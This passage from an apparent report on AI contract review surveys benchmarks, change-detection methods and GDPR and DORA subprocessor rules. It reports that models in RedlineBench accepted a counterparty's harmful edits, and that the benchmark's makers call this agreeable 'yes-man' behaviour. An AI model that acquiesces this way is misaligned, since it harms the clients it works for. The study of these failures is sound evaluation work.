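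The minimum of 30 is a convention. Eighteen types would pass with a minimum of 20, but only two with a minimum of 40. A minimum of 30 also doesn't give much certainty. If a model finds the clause in 27 of 30 contracts, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A company could not tell from such a test whether its system misses one clause in 20 or one in five.

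Many clauses that lawyers worry about appear in far fewer contracts than this minimum. Uncapped liability appears in 13 of the test contracts and joint ownership of intellectual property in seven. Only three contain a "most favored nation" clause, which promises one party terms as good as anyone else gets. If a model found the clause in all three, the same kind of calculation would put the lower limit of its true success rate at about 44%.

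*ContractEval* uses the same 102 contracts, so its results for rare clauses have the same weakness. GPT-4.1 mini reached an F1 score of about 0.9 for governing law and the parties' names, but scored close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership and the notice needed to prevent renewal. A small sample can reveal a problem this serious, but it isn't enough to show that a later model has solved it.

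A company can fill part of the gap by testing the system on contracts from its own archive. For example, it could collect 40 supplier contracts with uncapped liability and 40 without, have a lawyer mark the relevant passages, and run the system on all of them. The contracts without the clause are easy to forget because there is nothing to mark in them, but only they can show whether the system reports clauses that aren't there. If the archive contains just three examples of a clause, the company can't reliably estimate how often the system misses it, and should not treat a "no" from the system as settled when the clause matters.

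### Conditions, exceptions and cross-references

A system can find a clause and still report it incompletely. In *ContractEval*, GPT-4.1 wrongly reported that the clause was missing in 7% of the cases where one existed, and gave a complete answer in about 69%. In the remaining cases, roughly 24%, it returned some text but left out part of the labelled passage. The omission may be harmless, but it could also drop an exception at the end of a sentence.

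Yadav and Gurugubelli measured this kind of error directly. Whenever a model correctly detected a clause, a second AI model compared the extracted text with the experts' label. It checked numbers, dates, the strength of the obligation ("shall" or "may"), whether the clause was positive or negative, and whether any exceptions were missing. Across the four models being tested, the second model rejected 51% to 57% of the extracted clauses. The rate was 65% to 74% for obligations and rights, and 29% to 35% for dates and periods. Most of the rejections (62% to 71%) concerned the scope of the clause.

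These high rates should not be taken literally. One lost qualifier was enough to fail a whole clause, and an AI judge may reject wording that a lawyer would accept. The difference between categories is more informative, because all four models did far better on dates than on obligations. A date only has to match the one in the contract, while an obligation can contain several conditions. For example, a supplier may have to cover claims over its products, but only for products made before a certain date and "except as provided in Section 4.2". A summary that drops either condition still sounds right but misstates who has to pay for some claims.

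A clause that is "subject to Section 4.2" may be thirty pages away from that section. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses the term *cross-section defect* for a contradiction between two distant sections that are each fine on their own, so a reader can see the conflict only by looking at both. If a system retrieves only a few passages, or divides a long document among several AI agents, it may never compare the two sections, and it will correctly report that each is fine on its own. A company that uses such a system should at least have it follow every "subject to", "except as provided in" and defined term to the text it refers to, and add that text to the extracted clause.

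A model can have all the right clauses and still give a wrong answer. *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply several connected clauses to a set of facts. Its benchmark, ACE, contains 4,700 scenarios based on 633 contracts. GPT-4o broke each contract into clauses and mapped the links between them, such as a clause that defines a term for another or makes an exception to it. It then wrote scenarios with misleading details. In some, a company meets its obligations in a way that looks careless, while in others it breaches the contract but has a reasonable-sounding excuse. The tested model receives the scenario and the relevant clauses and must choose between "compliant", "non-compliant" and "not applicable".

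Five models scored between 34.5% and 56.8% without special training. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, and its 34.5% is what a program would get by answering "compliant" in all 1,100 test cases. Its very low F1 score also suggests that it gave nearly every case the same label. A contract review system that labels everything compliant would never send anything to a person for review.

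After training on other ACE scenarios, the five models scored between 73.9% and 78.9%. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how GPT-4o writes such scenarios. When Singh and colleagues tried the trained models on ContractNLI, an older test of whether a contract supports a given statement, three of the five gained less than five percentage points in accuracy and one got worse.

The largest model tested in *COMPACT* has 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, although the abstract describes the tested models as state of the art. The results are therefore relevant to companies that want to run a small model on their own machines, but they provide almost no evidence about the models behind current contract products. The labels are also imperfect. A legal expert who checked 50 scenarios agreed with 46 of them. In one respect, though, ACE is easier than real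 work, because it supplies the relevant clauses. A system that reviews a real contract has to find them first, and it can't reason about any it misses.

### Final checks for drafting errors

Cross-references can also be wrong in the contract itself. Before the parties sign, lawyers usually "scrub" the document, which means checking it one last time for drafting errors. A clause might refer to section 9.1 when it should refer to 10.1, or use a capitalised term that the contract never defines. If the liability clause makes an exception for breaches of "Data Security Obligations" but the contract doesn't define that term, the parties may later disagree about what the exception covers. Scrubbing is also a good test of whether a system can notice that something is absent, because it involves finding terms whose definitions are missing.

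*ContractScrub*, a 2026 benchmark from researchers at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, measures how well language models do this work. According to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on the publisher's own language model, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice went through 44 contracts from CUAD, recorded the errors they found and added more. Of the 3,014 items in the answer key, 1,505 are defined terms that the model has to list. The others are errors of eight types, including 689 capitalised terms without a definition, 317 defined terms that lack their capitals and 130 references to the wrong party. The model receives a full contract and one type of item to find, and has to list every instance with its location.

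The main score is average recall across all nine item types. According to the *ContractScrub* conference abstract, only one leading model scored above 0.60, although such models do well on general tests that seem to require similar skills.

A lawyer using a model with a recall of 0.60 could overlook more or fewer than 40% of the problems. The benchmark counts each occurrence separately. If an undefined term appears five times and the model reports it once, it gets credit for one in five, but a lawyer who sees that report can find the other four with a text search. The average also gives all nine types equal weight. Five of the error types have only 373 items between them, and a poor result on those can pull down the score of a model that lists defined terms almost perfectly. However, the instructions name the type of error, which makes the test easier. A general request to review the contract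 might turn up fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues compared ten large models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on a group of contract-understanding tests that includes *ContractScrub* and CUAD. The averages ranged from 68.3 to 77.2 out of 100, with 71.0 for their own model, Thomson-1.0-Large, and 68.4 for Qwen3.5-397B, the open model they built it from. But the group also contains tests on privacy policies and insurance, and in its version of CUAD, the model is given a single clause and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the clause grants a licence to the licensee's affiliates. The model can't overlook the clause because it doesn't have to search a contract for it. When a vendor quotes a CUAD score, a buyer should ask whether the model had to find the clauses in full contracts, and how often it gave an answer when there was nothing to find.

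## Judging whether a contract change is routine

Extraction shows what a document contains. To judge a change, the system also needs the terms that the new text would replace. It has to find every difference between the two versions and then decide which ones a person should see.

### Finding the differences

The basic method is a text comparison, like the "Compare" function in Word. The program finds the longest sequence of words that both versions share in the same order, and marks everything else as inserted or deleted. This takes no knowledge of law, and it finds every edit if both texts are accurate. *VersionRAG* (2025), which studies searches across several versions of a document, gives an example from Britain's Localism Act 2011. Two versions of one schedule, each about 105 kilobytes long, differ in a single subparagraph of the enacted text. A comparison program would catch this difference,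 which a person could easily overlook.

A company should run its own comparison even if the other side sends a redline, because anyone can switch off change tracking while making an edit.

Text comparison works less well when the other side reorganises the document. If a clause moves from page 3 to page 20, the program may show a long deletion and a long insertion, which makes a changed word inside the clause hard to spot. Some systems therefore first pair each clause in the new version with the most similar one in the old version, based on headings and wording, and then compare the two. A clause without a match is probably new or deleted. The pairing can go wrong if a contract has two similar clauses, such as a general liability cap and a separate one for data breaches.

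When a supplier sends its own contract, there is no earlier version to compare it with. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* describes splitting the customer's template into key concepts and asking a language model whether the supplier's contract contains each one. This approach can miss a difference because it relies on the model's reading from the start.

### Rules and model judgment

Once the system has a list of differences, it can apply a playbook rule, ask a language model for a judgment, or do both. An ordinary program can check a rule such as "at least 30 days' notice" by comparing numbers, but a rule such as "no unreasonable limits on our audit rights" requires judgment.

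Asking how a change affects the parties' obligations helps a reviewer decide whether it is material. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) proposes such a test for AI companies' published safety policies, under which a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what someone has to disclose, or the consequences. The same questions work for contracts. But under this test even a cut from 30 days' notice to 29 is material, so a company still needs a playbook that sets how much change it will tolerate.

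*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu et al., 2025) compares two ways of judging 430 contract revisions from Con Edison, a New York utility: a classifier trained on AI-written examples and a Llama language model without special training. In the table below, the last two columns are estimates based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, and the last row shows what a system would score by accepting every revision.

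| Method | Accuracy | Unacceptable revisions accepted | Acceptable revisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 84.7% | about 30% | about 8% |
| Llama, no training | 65.7% | about 13% | about 45% |
| Accept everything | 66.7% | 100% | 0% |

The classifier was much more accurate overall but let through more than twice as many unacceptable revisions as Llama. The labels are also imperfect. For most revisions, the researchers had no expert verdict, so they inferred one from past negotiations. They counted a provision as unacceptable if Con Edison's negotiators had edited it and acceptable if they had left it alone. An unacceptable revision that the negotiators overlooked would be labeled acceptable.

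Topollai and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence was often low when it was wrong. A company could send low-confidence cases to a lawyer, who would catch some of the misses.

### Why the size of an edit says little

Suppose a payroll contract lets the vendor suspend its service if the customer is 30 days late with a payment *and* has received a written warning. If the vendor changes "and" to "or", it can suspend the service without a warning. Similarly, changing "shall" to "may" in "the vendor shall encrypt all backups" makes encryption optional.

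A changed definition can affect clauses whose wording stays the same. Suppose "Customer Data" means all data that the retailer enters, and ten clauses use the term, including those on security, deletion and audits. If the vendor narrows the definition to data "stored in the production system", backups and test copies lose the protection of all ten. A text comparison shows only one edit, in the definitions section. The system therefore has to find every clause that uses the term and judge each one again under the new definition.

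A system that assesses clauses one at a time can easily misjudge whether a change is routine. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which another clause defines as only the names in an exhibit. Without the definition, GPT-5.6-terra wrongly concluded that the distributor had to report a similar name that was not in the exhibit. In Wu and Xiao's searches of the CUAD contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

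Supplying the definition fixed only about half the errors on contract questions. Some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. An AI model wrote the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of its contract answers, both agreed with only 13.

Programs that measure text similarity can give two versions of a contract a high score even when their legal meanings differ, so it is dangerous to treat very similar versions as equivalent. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", "before" with "after" or "and" with "or", or multiplying an amount by ten. On a scale where an unrelated sentence scores 0 and an identical one scores 1, the edited sentences scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on seven common similarity measures. A company that skipped reviewing changes that scored above 0.95 would miss most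 of these edits.

A method that tests whether each version logically follows from the other did much better, averaging 0.33 on the same scale. Baral cautions that such programs learn from many examples of negation and opposites, so they may recognise the form of these edits rather than their legal effect.

Baral also asked a language model to rate how well each edited sentence preserved the original's legal meaning. The average rating was 6.69 out of 10. Edits that turned a duty into an option scored 4.72, while those that turned an option into a duty scored 8.02, even though a new duty can be just as important to the party that has to perform it. The scoring instructions were part of the problem because they deducted only one point per error, even for a reversal of meaning. With a simpler instruction, the scores were much lower.

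Conversely, a long edit can be harmless. Renumbering a contract changes dozens of lines but no obligations, as long as the cross-references still work. The same distinction appears in Thai court cases that cite laws since amended. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 language models on such cases, giving them either the law in force at the time or the current version. Using the current version lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 on 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, but made no difference on 331 where it had changed only the wording. A system that flags every amendment would therefore raise many false alarms.

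### Small changes over several amendments

Suppose a playbook treats a cut of up to 10% in a supplier's liability cap as routine. The cap starts at €1 million, and each of five amendments cuts it by 10%:

€1,000,000 × 0.9⁵ = €590,490

The system marks all five amendments as routine, but together they reduce the cap by 41%. A fixed minimum in the playbook, such as €900,000, would have stopped the second amendment.

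For terms without a fixed minimum, the system should compare the amendment with the terms in force to show what is new, and with the last version that a lawyer approved to show the total change since then. The approved version must stay the same when the system accepts an amendment automatically, because otherwise each small cut becomes the starting point for the next one.

The second comparison can produce a lot of text. According to Morgan Lewis' *Practical Tips for Amending Complex Commercial Contracts* (2021), a large outsourcing deal can involve more than 50 to 75 documents and often needs many amendments. In the *VersionRAG* collection of British statutes, where successive versions are often years apart, the typical pair differs in 21.4% of its lines. It is more practical to show how a short list of important terms, such as liability caps and notice periods, has changed over time. skills.sh's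 *amendment-history* (2026), a set of instructions for AI assistants, includes a mode that traces one provision through all amendments to its current wording.

Changes to different clauses can also add up. A shorter period for objecting and a clause that treats silence as consent may each be tolerable alone, but together they mean that a customer who is slow to answer has agreed. Tracking each term separately won't reveal this, so a lawyer should occasionally review the accumulated changes together.

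### Updates that the vendor calls administrative

The party proposing a change often also writes the summary of it. That party may call the change an "administrative update" because it believes the description is accurate, or because it hopes nobody will object.

Zhu measured how completely AI companies described changes to their own safety policies. The companies' accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Changes that weakened a commitment were not specifically identified more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of it. The percentages don't apply to contracts, because these are public policies that companies can rewrite on their own. But vendors have a similar reason to say little about changes that customers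 might dislike.

A review system should therefore base its label on the comparison, and the model that judges the change shouldn't see the vendor's description first. If an update described as administrative reduces the customer's rights, that mismatch is a good reason to have a person review the update.

### Changes that the playbook does not cover

No playbook covers every contract change. A vendor might start using customer data to train AI models, or move support to a chatbot, years after the company wrote its rules. If the system can only choose between "complies" and "breaks a rule", it may mark the change as compliant because no rule prohibits it.

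Anthropic's *contract-review*, a set of instructions for Claude, tells the model to fall back on "widely-accepted commercial standards" if the company has no playbook, and to say so in the review. This is reasonable for a draft that a lawyer will read but a poor basis for automatic approval, because a term can be common in the market and still unacceptable to a particular company.

A model without company rules can also overlook much of what matters in a clause. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) asked AI models to review clauses from Japanese model contracts on behalf of a startup, list the risks and negotiation points, and suggest a revision. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points on checklists based on the official commentary, and smaller open models covered 17% to 24%. Opus 5.5 also wrote the checklists and graded the answers, so its result may be too high.

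If a change falls outside the playbook, the system should send it to a person. The company can then turn that person's decision into a new rule, so the next similar change may not need review.

### RedlineBench and the tendency to accept edits

The Crosby-micro1 RedlineBench (2026) tests how language models respond when the other side edits a contract. It simulates three negotiations over business software between a startup and a larger customer. Each has four rounds, in which the two sides take turns editing the draft. Lawyers first played the negotiations and wrote criteria for a good response in each round. The models then received the draft in Word, with a playbook for their side, and returned an edited version. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether that version met each criterion.

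GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 50.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 47.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 45.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 44.4%. Across the rounds, the models passed 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for keeping the other side's edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one.

micro1 attributes this gap to "yes-man" behaviour, meaning that developers have trained the models to be agreeable. But the test counts an edit as accepted if the model leaves it in the document, so a model that overlooks an edit also accepts it. A program that returned every draft untouched would pass all the criteria for accepting and none of those for rejecting. In one round, Claude Opus 4.8 came close to this, passing 98% of the first group and 6.6% of the second. That negotiation was one in which the instructions described the deal as a must-win, which also encouraged the models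 to accept more.

The number of edits may help explain the gaps. Opus 4.8 had the largest gap and made the fewest edits, 10.8 per task, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap and made 27.0. The lawyers made 29.5, but they often made several small edits to one paragraph, whereas the models usually replaced larger passages. Dividing the edits per task by the edits per paragraph gives about ten edited paragraphs for both Opus and the lawyers, and about 24 for GPT-5.5. Opus therefore seems to have edited as much of the contract as the lawyers did, but in the wrong places. GPT-5.5 may have rejected more bad edits partly because it changed so much of the text.

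The first round also points to poor prioritisation. Two of the three negotiations began with an unedited template, and the third with a services agreement that the startup had to adapt, so the other side had made no edits for the models to agree with. The models still scored worst in this round, between 17.9% and 30.3%, although the lawyers agreed most on what mattered there. This doesn't rule out micro1's explanation, because an agreeable model might also accept a template's terms too readily. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts against a simple version of that explanation. It found that models tend to answer "no" to survey-style questions, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

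A better test would require the model to accept or reject every edit explicitly and give a reason. If it still accepted the bad edits, it could not have done so by overlooking them. Review systems should work this way too, because an edit without a recorded decision would be easy to spot.

Both makers of the benchmark have a commercial interest in finding that models need more training from lawyers. Crosby is a law firm that was launching a research arm for legal AI agents at the same time, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026), and micro1 sells expert-made data for training AI models. The benchmark also covers only one type of contract, and Claude Fable 5 ran only once.

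### CLAUSE and the tendency to flag everything

Models can make the opposite mistake when asked to look for problems. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Some flaws contradict another part of the contract and others contradict the law. They include vague wording, missing terms and inconsistent use of definitions. The researchers then asked four models whether a contract contained any discrepancies.

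Gemini 2.5 Flash detected more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but its overall accuracy was only about 48%. The published scores imply that roughly half of the test contracts were unaltered and that the model flagged about 95% of those too, so its flags were not useful for telling altered contracts from unaltered ones. GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

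Some of the false alarms may be real discrepancies, because a long commercial contract can easily contain some that nobody planted. The four models are also older or smaller than those in RedlineBench. The test covers each type of flaw separately, so it doesn't show whether models notice several small changes that are harmful only in combination.

RedlineBench and CLAUSE differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast between them still suggests that companies should phrase their questions carefully. "Are there any problems in this contract?" encourages a model to answer "yes", while "respond to the other side's edits" allows it to leave most of them alone. The question for each edit should be more specific, such as whether the change reduces the customer's rights or adds to its duties. The company should test its system with the exact questions it will use, on both harmful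 and harmless edits.

### Checking numbers against a limit

A model can find the right clause but fail to check the number in it. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial agreement that must allow the sponsor at least 30 days to review a manuscript before publication. According to LegalOn, general-purpose models often find the sponsor's right of review and mark the requirement as met without checking the number of days.

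LegalOn ranked its own contract review software first. An AI judge compared LegalOn's review with a rival's twice, in reversed order, without knowing which was which. A product won only if the judge preferred it both times. Under this rule, LegalOn won 71% of its non-tied comparisons with the best rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is a preference rate, so it doesn't measure how often either system got the number wrong. The comparison was also uneven, because the rivals had to check the full contract against all the rules in one pass, while LegalOn ran about 21 separate checks. The result may be due more to asking one question at a time than to LegalOn's product.

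Companies can avoid this error by having the language model extract the number and its unit, and having an ordinary program compare them with the limit. The program also has to distinguish calendar days from working days and check when the period starts. Companies don't need to buy a particular product to do this.

### From 30 days' notice to 10

The payroll vendor's "routine administrative update" adds a subcontractor in India and shortens the notice period. The system should judge these changes separately, because a single label for the whole email could hide a harmful change behind a harmless one. The new subcontractor creates data protection duties, so a person would need to look at the email even if the notice period had stayed the same.

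For the notice period, the system compares the vendor's text with the amended DPA, which sets the period at 30 days. The edit changes only a number, so a similarity score would rate the two versions as nearly identical. Under Zhu's test, however, the change is material because it alters a threshold. If the retailer's playbook requires at least 30 days, a program can flag the change with a simple calculation. If the playbook has no rule on notice periods, the system should send the change to a person.

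The change could affect the retailer more than it first appears. Suppose the vendor announces another subcontractor on Friday, December 18, 2026. With 30 days' notice, the retailer has until January 17 to object. With 10 calendar days, it has until December 28, which leaves only four working days before the deadline, including Christmas Eve. In that time, someone has to notice the email, ask the vendor about the subcontractor, get an answer and decide whether to object. If the retailer's system sorts vendor notices once a week, most of the period could pass before anyone reads the email.

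The reviewer should see the old and new wording, the playbook rule and a date calculation like this one. A green or red label alone is not enough, because reviewers tend to defer to it. The reviewer should also check whether the vendor can shorten the period by email. If the DPA requires both parties to sign any amendment, the retailer can refuse and keep the 30 days. If the DPA lets the vendor change the terms unless the customer objects, the retailer could lose 20 days' notice of every future subcontractor by filing the email as routine.

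## Reviewing new subcontractors and changes in data processing

The other change in the payroll vendor's email is the new support company in India. A text comparison can show that the company is new to the vendor's list of subprocessors, but not whether the retailer should accept it. For that, a reviewer needs the answers to six questions:

1. Who is it? The reviewer needs the full legal name, because many companies can share one brand.
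2. What data will it see?
3. For what purpose?
4. From where? This includes the place where its staff work as well as the location of the servers.
5. Under which contract? The vendor's contract with the subprocessor should contain the same duties as the customer's DPA.
6. By when can the customer object?

The system should enter these answers in a fixed form and leave a field blank if the notice doesn't contain the answer. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) gives some support for this approach. Most of the language models it tested included nearly all the required information when drafting a product record with set fields, but they often left out items such as people's rights and storage limits when drafting GDPR impact assessments, which are less structured. The study is about drafting, but a blank field should be just as useful in review, because the reviewer can see what to ask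 the vendor.

### Notice and objection under Article 28

Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a vendor to get the customer's prior written authorisation, either specific or general, before using a subprocessor. Under a specific authorisation, the customer approves each subprocessor individually, so the vendor has no permission to go ahead if nobody reads the request. Under a general authorisation, the customer agrees in advance to the use of subprocessors, and the vendor must announce any addition or replacement so that the customer can object. If nobody objects, the change normally goes ahead. Overlooking a notice is therefore more dangerous under a general authorisation, so the system has to know which kind the data processing agreement contains.

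The rule on objections doesn't set a number of days. The law firm SEQ Legal calls it puzzling, partly because it doesn't define an "opportunity to object". An objection might force the vendor to drop the subprocessor, or it might only allow the customer to end the contract. The reviewer therefore needs to find out from the DPA how long the objection period is, what starts it, and what an objection achieves.

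Article 28 also requires the vendor to impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor, and the vendor remains fully liable to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position. The main changes it describes concern personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, not subprocessors. The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data could still have mattered indirectly, because some subcontractors handling coded data might no longer have counted as subprocessors. The member states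 rejected that change.

### How much checking regulators expect

*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, issued by the EU's privacy regulators through the EDPB in October 2024, says that a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor available, including subcontractors of subcontractors, however low the risk. The vendor should provide these details without being asked and keep them up to date. According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the Opinion also calls for a description of the processing that makes clear who is responsible for what.

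The controller must also verify that each subprocessor offers "sufficient guarantees" that it will protect the data. This duty applies at every level of risk, but a low-risk subprocessor needs less checking. The controller can rely on what the vendor provides and follow up if something is missing, wrong or questionable. For high-risk processing, it should check the vendor's information more thoroughly. The controller doesn't have to request every contract between the vendor and a subprocessor, but it has to decide case by case whether it needs to see one.

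The EDPB explains in its summary that the vendor proposes subprocessors, but the controller makes the final decision and is responsible for it. A DPA that lets the vendor ignore objections is hard to reconcile with this.

The Opinion seems to allow a review system to apply standing rules to low-risk subprocessors, but not to file notices without any verification. Regulators should ask whether the controller can show that it checked the guarantees. A log entry of "routine" shows only that the software assigned a label. A record of the subprocessor's legal name, the data it receives, the evidence of its security and the rule that allowed approval would be much more useful.

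### Stricter rules for banks and insurers

Financial companies must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law meant to protect the financial sector from technology failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds detailed rules on subcontracting, which apply when a subcontractor helps provide a technology service that supports a "critical or important" function of the financial company. The rules entered into force on July 22, 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

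| | GDPR, Article 28 | DORA subcontracting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New or replacement processor of personal data | Material change to subcontracting for a critical or important function |
| Notice period | No number of days | "Reasonable", but no number of days |
| If the customer is silent | Change normally goes ahead under a general authorisation | Change can go ahead when the notice period ends |
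| If the customer objects | Effect depends on the DPA | Customer requests modifications, and the contract can let it leave if the vendor goes ahead anyway |

A subcontractor can fall under DORA without handling any personal data. For example, a company that keeps a bank's payment network running may never see a customer's name. A system that searches vendor notices for "personal data" or "subprocessor" could miss a notice that this company is being replaced.

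The vendor only has to announce "material" changes, so it first decides which changes qualify. Changes it considers too small to announce never reach the bank's review system. A bank can reduce this problem by defining in the contract which changes count as material.

The bank also has to consider where the subcontractor and its parent company are located, where the subcontractor provides the service from, and where it stores and processes data. The bank must repeat much of its risk assessment periodically, even if it receives no notice. If a foreign group buys a subcontractor, the name on the vendor's list may stay the same, so comparing old and new lists would not reveal the change in ownership.

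The German retailer in the payroll example is not a financial company, so these rules don't apply to it. An insurer using the same vendor would have to decide whether payroll supports a critical or important function.

### Familiar names, new purposes and changed roles

A language model may classify a new subprocessor as low risk because it is a large cloud company whose name appears in many vendor lists. But the same cloud company might store encrypted backups for one vendor and analyse employees' support conversations for another. A company using the model can test for this error by replacing the well-known name in a notice with an invented one, while keeping the facts about the data, purpose and location the same. If the label changes from "routine" to "material", the model is relying on the name.

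A change of purpose is easier to miss because it may not involve a new company. Suppose a vendor's terms let it use support conversations "to answer customers' questions", and an update changes this to "to answer customers' questions and improve our services". The vendor could argue that improving its services includes training an AI model on the conversations. A system that looks only for new company names would miss the change.

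Such a change can also alter the vendor's legal role, because a vendor that starts using the data for its own purposes acts at least partly as a controller. LaCasse reports in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* that Vincent Rezzouk-Hammachi, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, thinks some technology vendors' processing would probably make them controllers under the GDPR. The DPA alone would then not be enough, because it covers only the processing the vendor does for the customer. The customer would also have to decide whether it may share the data for the vendor's purposes.

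A role change can appear in unremarkable wording, such as "each party is an independent controller of usage data". A system instructed to check a processor's duties may confirm that they are all still there and miss this sentence. It should therefore identify, as a separate step, which company decides the purpose of each use of the data.

### Objection periods that run out

A correct label is useless if it arrives after the deadline for objecting, so the system needs the date of the notice as well as the terms in the DPA. It also needs the address for objections, because an objection emailed to the vendor's sales contact may not count.

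Some DPAs let a vendor give notice by updating a web page. A system that reads only the inbox will miss these notices, so the company has to subscribe to the vendor's alerts or have software check the page regularly.

The review queue should put the earliest deadlines first. If the vendor hasn't answered an important question by the deadline, the customer can object, explain what is missing, and withdraw the objection later. Under DORA, a financial company that considers a material change too risky must object before the notice period ends, so it can't leave the notice in the queue while it waits for an answer.

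### Automated checks of data-processing agreements

Researchers have automated one part of this work, checking whether a data processing agreement (DPA) contains the clauses the GDPR requires. *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (Amaral, Azeem and colleagues, 2022) lists 45 requirements written with the law firm Linklaters. Of these, 26 are mandatory, and five of the mandatory ones concern subprocessors.

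Their program splits each sentence into phrases with different functions. In "the processor shall process personal data only on documented instructions from the controller", the action is "process", the actor is "the processor", the object is "personal data", and the rest is a constraint. The program then looks for a sentence in the DPA with matching phrases, and accepts related words such as "hire" for "engage". If the DPA promises help with reporting data breaches but doesn't mention the regulator, the program can identify the missing phrase.

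Similarity scores are as unreliable here as they are for small contract edits. In one example, a sentence about written agreements with subprocessors did not satisfy the requirement to get the controller's authorisation first, but it scored 0.52 out of 1 against that requirement. Another sentence scored the same against two requirements that it did satisfy.

Amaral and colleagues tested the program on 30 real DPAs. With 45 requirements each, that makes 1,350 checks:

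| | Requirement missing | Requirement satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Program reports it missing | 618 | 76 |
| Program reports it satisfied | 132 | 524 |

The program had a precision of 89.1% and a recall of 82.4%. But of the 656 requirements it reported as satisfied, 132, or about one in five, were actually missing from the agreements. Some of these were optional, so their absence wouldn't make a DPA unlawful, but the error rate is still far too high for automatic approval.

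Having a person check a small share of the sentences raised recall by 11.5 percentage points, to about 94%. The program scores each match by how many of the expected phrases it found, and the reviewer checked the weakest matches. These came to about 12 sentences per DPA, or about 6% of the more than 200 sentences in an average DPA in the test.

A year later, Azeem and Abualhaija (2023), in *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs*, compared ten methods that learn from labelled examples. They collected 163 DPAs, kept 30 for testing, and checked 19 mandatory provisions, all of them duties of the processor. Two early language models did best:

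| Model | How it labels sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Separate yes-or-no decision for each provision | 75.1% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa | One provision at most per sentence | 69.8% | 96.6% |

The two models had higher recall and lower precision than the 2022 program, although the comparison is rough because that program checked 45 requirements. The labelling method may explain part of the difference. A single sentence can satisfy two provisions, but RoBERTa could label it with only one, which could make the other look missing. Flagging more provisions as missing would catch more of the real gaps but also raise more false alarms.

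In the 2023 study, a provision counts as satisfied if the model matches at least one sentence to it. One wrong match can therefore hide a missing clause, even if the model classifies every other sentence correctly. Reviewers should see the matching sentence next to each provision so they can spot such errors.

Neither study tests whether a system can recognise an unexpected company or role. Amaral and colleagues gave their program the names of the controller and processor. Azeem and Abualhaija replaced the names with generic labels before classifying the sentences. Replacing the names makes sense for checking whether a clause exists, but it removes the information a reviewer would need to notice a new company or a vendor that has become a controller.

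### Tests of newer language models

Research on newer models is promising but provides little evidence about DPAs specifically. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation*, proposed a language-model approach that gives reasons for its decisions. They reported substantial gains in accuracy on DPAs but described the results as preliminary. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) tests whether a DPA sentence fulfils a given requirement. Its real contracts come from Azeem and Abualhaija's dataset, so it can't show how well a system would handle more recent agreements.

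Two studies from 2026 examine other compliance documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* compares language models with older programs on ten privacy policies. Every combination of model and instructions beat AutoCompliance, an older program that checks whether a policy gives people the information the GDPR requires. But privacy policies are public notices to individuals and don't contain the same clauses as a DPA.

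*CTRAG* (2026) describes a system that turns regulations into questions and searches a company's documents for the answers, including cases where an outside provider meets the requirement. In a trial at one of the Big Four professional services firms, it had a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 78%, which implies a precision of about 72%. At that recall, the system missed about three in 20 non-compliance cases, although the abstract says the result ensures "minimal missed non-compliance cases".

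Current models may well find DPA clauses more reliably than the 2023 classifiers did, but these studies don't show by how much. A company can test a model by having a lawyer remove required clauses from some of its own DPAs and checking whether the model flags the omissions.

### A complete agreement can still be wrong

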